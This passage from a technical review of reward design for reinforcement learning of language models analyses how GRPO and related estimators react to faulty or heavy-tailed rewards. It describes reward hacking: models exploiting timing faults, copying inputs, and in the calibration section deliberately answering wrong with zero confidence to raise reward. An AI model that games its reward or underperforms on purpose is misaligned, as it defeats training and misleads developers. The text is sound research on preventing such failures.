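For eight outputs the limit is 2.65. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger because it divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$. The limit is then $(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$, or 2.47 for eight outputs. When one output passes and the other seven fail, the pass already reaches the limit, so a faulty reading of 50 cannot produce a larger advantage than an ordinary rare success does.

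Li, Tian and colleagues show that as one reward grows without limit, its advantage approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$ and every other advantage approaches $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$, which is −0.38 for eight outputs. The differences between the honest outputs' advantages therefore shrink toward zero. The table shows this for seven honest speedups, from 1.0 to 1.6 in steps of 0.1, plus the faulty reading of 50.

| Reward for a speedup $s$ | Faulty reading | Best honest | Worst honest | Gap between honest |
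|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$, faulty reading absent | – | 1.50 | −1.50 | 3.00 |
| $s$ | 2.65 | −0.36 | −0.40 | 0.04 |
| $\ln s$ | 2.63 | −0.20 | −0.58 | 0.39 |
| $s/(1+s)$ | 2.56 | 0.01 | −0.80 | 0.81 |
| $s$, capped at 3 | 2.51 | 0.15 | −0.86 | 1.01 |

Without the fault, GRPO raises the probability of the three fastest programs and lowers that of the three slowest. With the fault, it lowers the probability of all seven by nearly the same amount. Capping the reading at 3 restores about a third of the original gap and makes the best honest program's advantage positive again, but the faulty program's own advantage drops only from 2.65 to 2.51. The cap protects what the model learns from the other outputs but does very little to stop it learning from the fault. If the reading of 50 came from a trick that the model can repeat, GRPO will reinforce the trick almost as strongly with the cap as without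 it.

Li, Tian and colleagues measured the loss of contrast on real reward data by shifting one reward in each of 5,000 saved groups of 16 outputs, without retraining any model. They measured the shifts in standard deviations of all the saved rewards, a unit about seven times the typical spread within a group. After a shift of 4 units, standard normalisation kept 14.5% of the differences between the other outputs, and after 16 units it kept 3.6%. The rewards came from a learned reward model scoring mathematics answers, so the results show how normalisation behaves on realistic groups, but not how often a program's measurements go wrong.

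### Ties and near-ties

A bound can cause the opposite failure. When every output in a group earns the maximum, the rewards give no signal, and only the penalty for differing from the reference model still affects the update. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes training an agent to operate phone apps with rewards between 0 and 1. The share of advantages within 0.01 of zero rose from 14% at the start to 48% later, as the agent became more consistent and the outputs in a group more often all succeeded or all failed.

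Their repair puts two imaginary rewards, 0 and 1, into every group before computing the mean and standard deviation. In this basic form, if all eight real outputs earn 1, each gets an advantage of 0.33, and if all eight earn 0, each gets −0.33. Such anchors only make sense when the reward has known limits, which is an argument for a bound that has nothing to do with large updates. They cannot say which of eight equal outputs is better, though. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) works through a related idea, adding $k$ artificial failures to an all-correct group of $G$. Each correct output then gets an advantage of

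$$\sqrt{\frac{k(G+k-1)}{G(G+k)}},$$

which rises with $k$, from 0.33 for one added failure to 0.97 for eight when $G$ is 8. The derivation stands under a heading that denies that a larger advantage leads to better performance.

Near-ties are a bigger problem, because scaling all the reward differences by the same factor doesn't change GRPO's advantages. Speedups of 1.0000, 1.0001, ..., 1.0006 receive the same advantages as 1.0, 1.1, ..., 1.6, from −1.5 to 1.5, as long as the constant in the denominator is small enough. If the true times are equal and the differences are timer noise, GRPO trains on the noise as strongly as it would on real speedups. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two outputs, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference, so 1.0001 against 1 counts as much as 50 against 1.

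GRPO's normalisation can also undo saturation. With the reward $s/(1+s)$, speedups of 100 and 106 earn 0.9901 and 0.9907. In PPO without further rescaling, that difference has almost no effect, as the designer presumably intended. But if all the programs in a GRPO group have speedups in that range, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the advantages as large as they would be in a group with widely spread rewards.

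In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) encountered nearly tied rewards while training models to recommend films from Reddit threads. One reward they considered scored a title by the share of a thread's responders who named it, which is at most 1. If one list in a group of eight contains a title that one responder in 40 named and the other lists miss it, the reward is only 0.025, yet the advantage is essentially the same as if all 40 had named the title. A Llama-3.2-3B run with this reward diverged, and its KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A run on another model with a control on answer length trained normally. They call this amplification of small rewards a worst case.

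They chose a 0/1 reward instead, for a reason that also applies outside recommendations. In a group of eight with 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation is either zero or between 0.33 and 0.50, so when it isn't zero, the scaling from dividing by it varies between groups by a factor of at most 1.51. Graded rewards between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation arbitrarily close to zero, so bounding them does not protect GRPO from near-ties. The protection comes from a minimum gap between different rewards, which a designer can create by rounding running times to steps larger than the timer's noise.

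A wrong verdict on a pass-or-fail task has a milder effect. In *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026), wrong verdicts multiply the expected signal by $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$, where $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers the checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers it rejects. They also change the standard deviation of the rewards. With a pass rate of 0.25 and both error rates at 10%, the expected gap in advantage between right and wrong answers drops from 2.31 to 1.75. Under the paper's model, GRPO still improves on the starting policy but settles at a lower accuracy than with a perfect checker.

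There is evidence that amplified noise is not always harmful. In *ReDit*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) deliberately added random noise to pass-or-fail rewards, which gives every tied group full-size random advantages. On average, their models matched ordinary GRPO in about a tenth of the steps and finished 4% ahead after similar training. The noise may do little damage because the random pushes average out in tied groups, which had no signal to lose, and because small noise cannot hide the gap between 0 and 1 in the other groups. Their baseline runs also show that bounding the reward does not guarantee stable gradients. With discrete rewards, the gradient still swung between almost nothing and sharp spikes, which they attribute to ties and to outputs that suddenly start to succeed.

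### Changing the estimator instead of the reward

A designer can keep the reward formula and change how the algorithm computes advantages from it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO and Dr. GRPO with DAPO, another popular method, which changes which groups contribute to the update. None of the three methods changes how the outputs within a group compare with each other. The last column of the next table shows this comparison as the faulty reading's advantage divided by the gap between the advantages of the best and worst honest programs. The table uses the same group as before, with uncapped speedups as rewards.

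| Estimator | Faulty reading | Gap between honest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO: mean and standard deviation | 2.65 | 0.04 | 71 |
| Mean only | 42.6 | 0.60 | 71 |
| Median and median absolute deviation | 243 | 3.00 | 81 |
| Median and bounded credit | 2.50 | 1.43 | 1.7 |
| Tail-likelihood weights | 42.4 | 0.16 | 266 |

Subtracting only the mean keeps the honest gap at its true size of 0.60 but leaves the advantage unbounded. It therefore suits rewards that are already bounded, and brings back all of PPO's trouble with spikes when they are not. In return, it protects against near-ties. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, describe each reward as a true value plus noise. When the true values in a group are close together, most of the standard deviation comes from noise, and dividing by it scales the noise up to the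 size of an ordinary advantage. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions, using finely graded scores from a learned reward model, and removing the division raised its win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6%. Removing it made little difference on mathematics with 0/1 rewards, as expected, because near-ties cannot occur there.

Another approach is to measure from the median, which one extreme value can hardly move. Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, addresses advantages that have the wrong sign. In the speedup example, the faulty reading turns the advantages of the programs at 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 from positive to negative. When Kim reversed the signs of a random share of the advantages during training, accuracy fell steadily as the share rose. Kim's method subtracts the group's median from each reward and divides by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of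 the rewards from that median. With two outputs per prompt, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on school mathematics from 78.9% to 83.5%. With eight outputs the gain was 0.07 points, so the method mostly helps when groups are very small.

The same formula fails on an unbounded reward. The faulty reading barely changes the median or the median absolute deviation, so its advantage grows with the size of the error and reaches 243 here. Li, Tian and colleagues prove that any estimator that subtracts a robust centre and divides by a common scale has one of two problems. Either the scale does not grow with the outlier and the outlier's advantage has no limit, or the scale does grow and the differences between the other rewards vanish after division. In their test on saved rewards, replacing the mean with a robust centre while keeping a standard scale preserved 3.5% of the contrast after the largest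 shift, compared with 3.6% for ordinary GRPO.

Their solution bounds each output's distance from the centre before computing the scale. A distance $u$ becomes

$$\frac{u}{\sqrt{1 + (u/\kappa)^2}},$$

which is close to $u$ when $u$ is small and never exceeds $\kappa$ in size. With this bounded credit, 52% of the contrast survived the largest shift. In the table, where the centre is a plain median and $\kappa$ is 1, the faulty reading counts for 1.7 times the honest gap instead of 71 times. This is really a saturating reward whose midpoint follows the group. It avoids fixing one cap for every task, but $\kappa$ is still in units of reward, so a value that suits speedups near 1 would flatten honest differences in a group that ranges from 5 to 50.

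The training results provide less evidence about bounded credit than the contamination test does. Li, Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a learned reward model, using three runs per method. Changing only the advantages raised the average over five benchmarks by 1.0 point, changing only the probability ratios raised it by 2.2, and changing both raised it by 4.0. The combined method also gained 2.1 points with a bounded answer checker, where extreme rewards cannot occur, so protection from outliers cannot explain all of its benefit.

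Another alternative is to select prompts. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found in *RAGEN-2* that the part of the gradient due to the task grows with the variance of a prompt's rewards, while the part due to the KL and entropy terms stays the same. They sorted prompts by variance and trained a separate run on each quarter, and performance fell steadily from the highest quarter to the lowest. Their filter keeps the highest-variance prompts that together account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. Averaged over four tasks, it raised peak success by 6.9 points with PPO, 3.7 with GRPO and 0.8 with Dr. GRPO. The advantage disappeared in a navigation game once chance decided at least 80% of the moves, because variance then mostly reflected luck.

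Bounding the reward matters more for this filter than for the algorithms it is used with. The group with the faulty reading has a variance of about 260, compared with 0.04 without that reading. If one prompt in a batch of eight had such a reading and the other seven did not, that prompt would account for more than 99% of the summed variance, and the filter would discard the other seven.

### The case for keeping magnitude

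Everything so far treats the reading of 50 as an error. If it is genuine, it may be the most useful output in the batch, and a cap throws away the reason why. The expected value of a non-negative reward equals the area under the curve of the probability of exceeding each threshold $\tau$. For an increasing reward formula $f$ applied to a measured quality $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(q)] = f(0) + \int_0^\infty f'(\tau)\, \Pr(q > \tau)\, d\tau.$$

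The slope $f'(\tau)$ is the weight the designer gives to exceeding level $\tau$. A cap at 3 gives full weight to every level below 3 and none to levels above it, while a saturating formula lowers the weight gradually as $\tau$ rises.

In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) argue for giving more weight to reward levels that a model rarely reaches. Their method, TailRL, maximises the average logarithm of the probability of exceeding a reward level, which weights each level by one over that probability. In a group of outputs, this amounts to sharing one unit of credit per unit of reward equally among the outputs that exceed each level, then subtracting the group's average.

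In their test on program speed, Qwen3-1.7B had to rewrite slow C++ programs. The reward was 0 for a wrong program and the speedup for a correct one. Before training, 74.4% of its attempts were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. In an example group of 16, twelve programs are wrong, three are copies of the input with a speedup of 1, and one has a speedup of 3. GRPO gives each copy an advantage of 0.80 and the fast program 3.36, a ratio of about 4. TailRL's weighting gives them 0.06 and 2.06, a ratio of 33. If the 2.1% held for every problem, about seven groups in ten would contain no faster program, and in those a copy would be the best output available.

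After the same amount of training, with three seeds each, GRPO and RLOO had both learned to copy the input. RLOO also compares outputs within a group but does not divide by the standard deviation. More than 98% of their programs were correct, but the best of 1,024 attempts averaged a speedup of 0.98 for GRPO and 0.96 for RLOO. TailRL wrote correct programs less often, but its best attempts averaged 7.7, and its mean reward was also far higher, at 2.92. Copying was therefore not the best policy even by mean reward, which GRPO and RLOO are meant to raise. They had settled on it because it earned reward reliably from the start. On text mazes, TailRL outperformed GRPO and RLOO mainly where the starting model almost never found a shortest path.

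A cap at 3 would have given a program with a speedup of 7.7 the same reward as one with a speedup of 3. But TailRL is also the estimator most affected by the faulty reading in the table, with a ratio of 266. Ramasubramanian and colleagues timed programs on gem5, a processor simulator, so timing noise could not produce a false speedup. A designer who times programs on real hardware could instead set the cap above any speedup that seems plausible for the task. That would preserve the difference between 3 and 7.7 and limit the reward for an impossible 50, but it would not protect against false speedups below the cap.

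## Derivations: when a reward formula pays more for a worse answer

Suppose the training algorithm has no noise or critic errors and finds the policy with the highest average reward. Any remaining fault then lies in the reward formula. Some formulas give a worse answer a higher reward than a better one. Making the reward bounded and monotone prevents some of these faults, but the exact conditions for preventing them are usually different from boundedness and monotonicity.

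### Sums and the weight on correctness

Take the reward $R = \alpha c + a$, where $c$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, $\alpha$ is the weight on correctness, and $a$ is the total of all other terms. If $a$ can lie anywhere between $m$ and $M$ for correct and wrong outputs alike, the worst correct output earns $\alpha + m$ and the best wrong one earns $M$. Every correct output therefore beats every wrong one exactly when

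$$\alpha > M - m.$$

The weight on correctness must exceed the full range of the other terms. If any of those terms is unbounded, no finite weight is large enough.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and every answer loses 0.001 for each token above or below a target length. A correct answer that is 1,500 tokens off target scores −0.5, while a wrong answer of exactly the right length scores 0. Limiting outputs to 4,096 tokens would bound the penalty at about 4.1, so the reward for correctness would have to be larger than that to guarantee that correct answers always score higher than wrong ones. The designer could instead cap the penalty below 1.

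Even then, the reward can discourage attempts at hard problems, because the condition compares finished outputs and a policy must choose how to answer before knowing whether it will succeed. Suppose the penalty is capped at 0.5, the correctness weight $\alpha$ is 1, and a hard problem needs long reasoning that incurs the full penalty and succeeds 30% of the time. Attempting it earns $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$ on average, while a wrong answer of the target length earns 0. An attempt with success probability $p$ is worthwhile only if $\alpha p$ exceeds the extra penalty, which here requires $\alpha$ to be above 1.67. No fixed $\alpha$ is enough for every problem, because $p$ can be arbitrarily small.

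A sum of bounded terms can also violate the condition. In *GDEPO*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write mathematical proofs for the proof checker Lean. A valid proof received 1 and an invalid one −1. Two further terms, for repetition and length, each ranged from −1 to 1 and had the same weight as correctness. Correctness could change the total by 2 and the other two terms together by 4, so a short, varied invalid proof could score nearly 1 while a long, repetitive valid one scored nearly −1.

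On MiniF2F, a set of 244 competition problems, GRPO training with this sum produced outputs 18% shorter than training with a reward for correctness alone. It also lowered the pass rate, averaged over ten runs, from 84.8% to 83.2%. On the harder PutnamBench, the number of solved problems fell from 27 to 24.

Yan and colleagues blame the negative advantages that correct proofs can receive. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so training makes a correct output with a below-average total less likely. They state that this happens exactly when the correct outputs average less than the whole group, but that condition is sufficient, not necessary. Suppose six correct outputs earn 1.9, a seventh earns 1.0 and a wrong one earns 0.9. The correct outputs average 1.77 and the whole group averages 1.66, yet the seventh correct output gets an advantage of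 −1.61.

Here every correct output still ranks above the wrong one, and the negative advantage only moves probability towards better correct outputs, as the designer intended. The formula is faulty if it also ranks wrong outputs above correct ones, as the weights in *GDEPO* allow.

Their solution takes the sign of the advantage from the checker and only its size from the other terms. On prompts with a low pass rate, they rescale the total of the other terms within each group to a score $\hat{S}$ between 0 and 1. A correct output then gets the advantage $\hat{S}$ and a wrong one gets $-(1-\hat{S})$. With this method, the pass rate on MiniF2F was 85.3%, and outputs were still 7% shorter than when only correctness was rewarded. That run also used a larger share of hard problems than the two runs it was compared with, which may account for some of the improvement.

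Under this method, a correct output gets an advantage of exactly 0 if it has the lowest $\hat{S}$ in its group. Hard problems may need long proofs, so the only correct output in a group could well have the lowest $\hat{S}$, and the model would learn nothing from it. A positive minimum advantage for correct outputs would fix this.

### Gates and products

A correctness gate sets the reward to $R = cQ$, where $c$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and $Q$ combines everything else the designer values. Because the gate multiplies instead of adding, there is no weight to tune between correctness and $Q$. As long as $Q$ is positive for every correct output, correct outputs always earn more than wrong ones, whatever the scale of $Q$. A difficult attempt with probability $p > 0$ of being correct is also always worth making, because its average reward $pQ$ is above the 0 for giving up.

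$Q$ must be positive, a requirement that is easy to overlook. If $Q$ is the natural logarithm of the speedup, a correct program that runs at half the baseline's speed earns −0.69, less than a program that fails its tests. Clipping the logarithm to between −2 and 2 and adding 3 gives every correct program a reward between 1 and 5, which is more than a failing program earns.

A gate does not limit how large $Q$ can become. If $Q$ is the speedup itself, the reward still grows without limit as the measured time approaches zero, so an unreliable policy can earn more on average than a reliable one. Suppose a cautious policy writes programs that pass the tests 90% of the time with a speedup of 2, while an aggressive policy's programs pass 30% of the time with a speedup of 7. The cautious policy earns 1.8 on average and the aggressive one 2.1, so a perfect optimiser would choose the aggressive policy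 even though it produces only a third as many correct programs.

Bounding $Q$ on both sides limits this trade. If $Q$ lies between positive numbers $a$ and $b$ for correct outputs, a policy can earn a higher expected reward than another only if its pass rate is more than $a/b$ times the other's. With $Q$ between 1 and 2, giving up more than half of the correct programs can never raise the expected reward. The lower limit matters as much as the upper one because the threshold depends only on their ratio.

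The same reasoning applies to checker errors. Suppose a trick produces a false pass once in 100 attempts, with a recorded speedup of 1,000. With the raw ratio as the reward, the trick earns 10 on average, compared with 1.8 for the cautious policy. With $s/(1+s)$, where $s$ is the speedup, the trick averages 0.01 and the cautious policy 0.60. A bound therefore removes the incentive to use tricks that rarely work, but a trick that works every time still earns 0.999, which is more than the honest program earns.

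Multiplication also has a drawback that addition avoids. If $R = xyz$, the effect of changing $y$ is proportional to $xz$, so improving $y$ doesn't increase the reward when $x$ or $z$ is zero. A model that passes its tests 5% of the time will produce no correct program in about 66% of groups of eight, and every output in those groups will get a reward of 0, even if the outputs differ in speed or style.

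Adding more gates makes this worse. If an output must meet three independent requirements and each is met 20% of the time, only 6% of groups contain an output with a reward above zero. A sum would reward each requirement separately, and 83% of groups would contain an output that meets a given requirement. A designer can gate the terms that are meaningless for wrong outputs, such as speed, and add small rewards for the others, provided the added terms meet the condition for sums.

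### Rewards for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues trained a model to state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 with each answer, and gave it the reward $c - (q-c)^2$, which is 1 for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model honestly reports $q = p$, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p)^2 - (1-p)p^2 = p^2.$$

This always rises with $p$, so the model always benefits from choosing the answer that is more likely to be right.

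The logarithmic score instead adds $\ln q$ if the answer is right and $\ln(1-q)$ if it is wrong. Honest confidence then earns

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which falls until $p = 1/(1+e)$, or about 0.27, and climbs back to 0 only at about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns exactly 0, because $\ln 1 = 0$. It therefore beats an honest attempt that has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

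The next table adds two formulas that Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) also tested in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. One doubles the Brier penalty. The other, the Brier-log hybrid, gives $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one.

| Chance of being right | Correctness, Brier | Correctness, double Brier | Correctness, log | Brier-log hybrid |
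|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 | 0.01 |
| 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.12 | −0.31 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | 0.15 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Bounded? | yes | yes | no | no |

Damani and colleagues give the exact condition for rewards of the form $\lambda c - S(q, c)$. Here $\lambda$ is the weight on correctness and $S$ is a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. That property makes honest confidence optimal for any given answer. Among honestly reported answers, a more probable one never earns less if and only if

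$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

This is because the slope of the honest reward is $\lambda$ minus the left-hand side. For the Brier penalty, that side is $1 - 2p$, which never exceeds 1, so a correctness weight of $\lambda = 1$ is enough. For the logarithmic score, it is $\ln((1-p)/p)$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so no weight is enough. Doubling the Brier penalty raises the maximum to 2, so a weight of 1 is no longer enough, even though the reward is still bounded.

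Tan and colleagues extend the result to rewards in which the amount given for correctness depends on confidence. They show that, for any smooth reward that makes honest confidence optimal, if a right answer receives at least as much reward as a wrong one as the stated confidence approaches 0, it does so at every confidence level. This is because raising the confidence can only increase the reward for a right answer and reduce it for a wrong one.

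The Brier-log hybrid meets this condition even though its penalty for a confident wrong answer is unbounded. The double Brier penalty is bounded but fails it. Bounding the reward is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent deliberate errors.

The same derivation predicts that a model would keep trying on questions it finds easy and give up on hard ones. The slope of the honest reward never decreases as $p$ rises, so the best strategy is either full effort or deliberate failure. Tan and colleagues warn that developers might miss the model giving up if overall accuracy rose during training.

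### Whether models learn to answer wrongly on purpose

Damani and colleagues first tested the prediction on an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and could either predict the next draw or answer −1, which was always wrong. Qwen2.5-7B trained with the logarithmic score answered −1 with zero confidence on nearly every question. Its accuracy fell to 0, while its calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was perfect. With the Brier penalty, its accuracy reached 34.4%.

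They found no such behaviour on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy was 59.5% with the logarithmic score and 62.1% with the Brier penalty. They concluded that hacking may not occur on many datasets and probably depends on the data and model size.

Tan and colleagues then showed that it occurs on realistic datasets. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training. For the modified version of HotpotQA, they removed two source paragraphs at random, so some questions lacked information needed to answer them.

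| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 21.0 | 65.7 |
| Correctness, Brier | 31.2 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 | 65.0 |
| Correctness, double Brier | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 | 65.1 |
| Correctness, log | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 | 64.7 |
| Correctness, 0.19 × log | 31.4 | 42.6 | 62.7 | 20.9 | 65.4 |
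| Brier-log hybrid | 31.7 | 29.2 | 61.1 | 19.2 | 64.4 |

On DeepMath, both hackable rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. On modified HotpotQA, the model trained with the double Brier penalty lost about 16% of its correct answers to easy questions and 54% of those to hard ones, the selective pattern the theory predicts. The logarithmic score caused larger losses, as expected from its higher threshold for giving up (65% compared with 50%). Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with zero confidence.

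There was hardly any loss on ordinary HotpotQA. This fits the earlier result, because Damani and colleagues had measured accuracy on questions that came with all the necessary paragraphs.

Reducing the weight on the logarithmic score to 0.19 removed the problem, although the score remained unbounded in principle. With that weight, a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence would increase the expected reward only when the chance of being right is below about 1.3%. But the model could not state a confidence below about 0.5%, and even at that value a right answer earned slightly more reward than a wrong one, so deliberate errors never increased it.

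Meeting the condition does not guarantee good training. The hybrid cannot reward deliberate errors, but accuracy on hard DeepMath questions was 12.7 points lower than with a correctness-only reward. Its unbounded penalty for confident errors may have made learning harder, which would be an optimisation problem rather than an incentive problem.

Another solution is to keep the score unchanged and restrict which tokens it trains. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) used the logarithmic score with no reward for correctness. The model first wrote an answer, which training treated as fixed, and the reward affected only the tokens stating its confidence. The model could therefore gain nothing by answering wrongly on purpose. On trivia questions, accuracy was 63.1% before and after training, while the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.35 to 0.02.

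When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, accuracy fell to 0% if the reward applied to the whole output, but stayed at 62.0% if it applied only to the discussion of uncertainty and the stated confidence.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues also truncated confidence to the range 0.001 to 0.999, which makes the worst score $\ln 0.001$, about −6.9. They rescaled the scores to lie between −1 and 1. Their model stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, so the truncation mainly determines when it should claim certainty. With these values, a 10 has a higher expected score than a 9 only if the answer has more than about a 97.8% chance of being right.

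The truncation bounds the reward, but it would not prevent deliberate errors if the same reward also trained the answers. The difference $S(p,1) - S(p,0)$ can still reach 6.9 before rescaling, so preventing those errors would require a bonus of at least that much for a correct answer.

### Same order, different gambles

Every strictly monotone formula ranks individual outcomes the same way. A speedup of 20 ranks above 2, and 2 above 1, whether the reward is the speedup, its logarithm or $s/(1+s)$. But a policy produces a range of outcomes and training maximises their average reward, so different formulas can rank the same two policies differently.

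Suppose one policy always produces a speedup of 2, and another produces 1 in 90% of cases and 20 in the remaining 10%.

| Reward | Always 2 | 1 (90%) or 20 (10%) | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup $s$ | 2 | 2.9 | gamble |
| $\ln s$ | 0.69 | 0.30 | always 2 |
| $s/(1+s)$ | 0.67 | 0.55 | always 2 |
| $s$, capped at 3 | 2 | 1.2 | always 2 |

Only transformations of the speedup $s$ of the form $ks + b$, with $k$ positive, preserve the ranking of all possible gambles by expected speedup. A formula that flattens as the speedup grows favours reliable results over rare large ones. With the logarithm, the gamble has the same expected reward as a guaranteed speedup of 1.35.

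The right ranking depends on how people will use the programs. If each program replaces a 10-second baseline and runs equally often, the reliable policy's programs take 5 seconds and the gambler's take 9.05 on average. Raw speedup then ranks the gambler higher even though it saves less time, and the flattened formulas correct this mistake. But if a user can generate ten programs and keep the fastest, the gambler finds a speedup of 20 about 65% of the time. The fastest of its ten programs has an average speedup of about 13.4, so a saturating reward would train the wrong policy for that user.

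A designer who transforms a graded reward to keep training stable therefore also decides how much risk the policy should take.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

A measurement error can turn the raw ratio's preference for gambles into a serious fault. Many training methods rely on the KL penalty to contain such errors. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

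Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the trained policy produces output $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability under the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two models match and grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that the reference model rarely produces. The penalty is intended to outweigh the reward from exploiting a rare error.

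*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model that are no more useful than that model. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of an error larger than $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows.

Their construction makes huge errors slightly more common. Suppose the reference model's outputs receive a false reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and a new policy raises that probability to $10/t$. Each such output earns more than $t$, so together they add about 10 or more to the average reward, whatever the value of $t$. The KL divergence, however, shrinks as $t$ grows:

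| Probability of a false reward above $t$ | KL divergence, $t$ = 1,000 | KL divergence, $t$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1/t^2$ (heavy-tailed) | 0.08 | 0.00015 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light-tailed) | 9.9 | 10 |

With the heavy tail, the policy needs a false reward only once in 100,000 outputs when $t$ is a million, so its KL divergence from the reference model is almost zero. With the light tail, the divergence stays near 10 because huge errors are so rare under the reference model.

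The theorem shows that these policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence. They tested two learned reward models and found reward distributions that looked mostly light-tailed. An adversarial search found an input with a higher reward, but using it 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13.35.

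A speedup ratio is more likely to produce heavy tails than those reward models are. Suppose timing faults can produce any reading near zero with roughly equal probability. If the baseline's time is $t_0$, a speedup above $x$ requires a reading below $t_0/x$, which has probability proportional to $1/x$. That tail is even heavier than the one in the table. Taking the logarithm of the speedup removes the heavy tail without bounding the reward, because the probability of a log speedup above $y$ is proportional to $e^{-y}$, which is light-tailed.

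A bounded reward rules out this failure. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in average reward to $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$. A KL divergence of 0.08 can then raise the average by at most 0.2, and a divergence near zero can hardly raise it. The bound must apply to each reward before averaging. Kwa and colleagues point out that if a bounded function is applied to the average reward instead, then once rare errors have pushed the average close to the limit, the policy does best by staying near the reference model and improving nothing.

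They also warn that a bound can introduce an error when extreme outcomes are real. If a trading agent's profits are clipped, a large loss and a ruinous one receive the same reward once both pass the limit, so training does not teach the agent to avoid the ruinous loss more.

A bound also does not stop a policy from exploiting a flaw that earns a reward within the normal range. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the output's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the reference model uses a trick once in 10,000 outputs, the trick earns the maximum reward of 1, and every other output earns 0.5. The best policy then uses the trick 1.5% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and 69% of the time with $\beta = 0.05$.

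When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ prevents training from multiplying the odds of a trick by more than $e^{1/\beta}$. This limit is useful only if $\beta$ is large enough. Many designers omit the penalty. Damani and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both trained without it, so their objectives did not penalize adopting a rare trick.

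## Experiments that cap the reward

A designer can cap the score of a finished output, the total of its step scores, or the advantages the algorithm computes from these scores. In experiments, capping a learned score kept PPO stable, and capping the total of step scores stopped a model from padding its answers. But agents trained with GRPO collapsed when given an added reward, even though its total could never exceed 1% of the reward for success.

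### Capping a learned score

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better, and its score becomes the reward for training the policy. No program checks the answers, so the study is only indirect evidence about verifiable rewards. The reward model picked the better answer only about 70% of the time, which left the policy many more errors to exploit than a good test suite would. The effect of large rewards on PPO's critic is more likely to apply to verifiable rewards, because it does not depend on where the rewards come from.

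Fu and colleagues propose two design principles. The reward should be bounded, because large rewards give the critic targets that are hard to fit. It should also rise quickly at first and then level off, because they found high scores less trustworthy than low ones. Their formula, Preference as Reward or PAR, is

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\!\left(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{(m)}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

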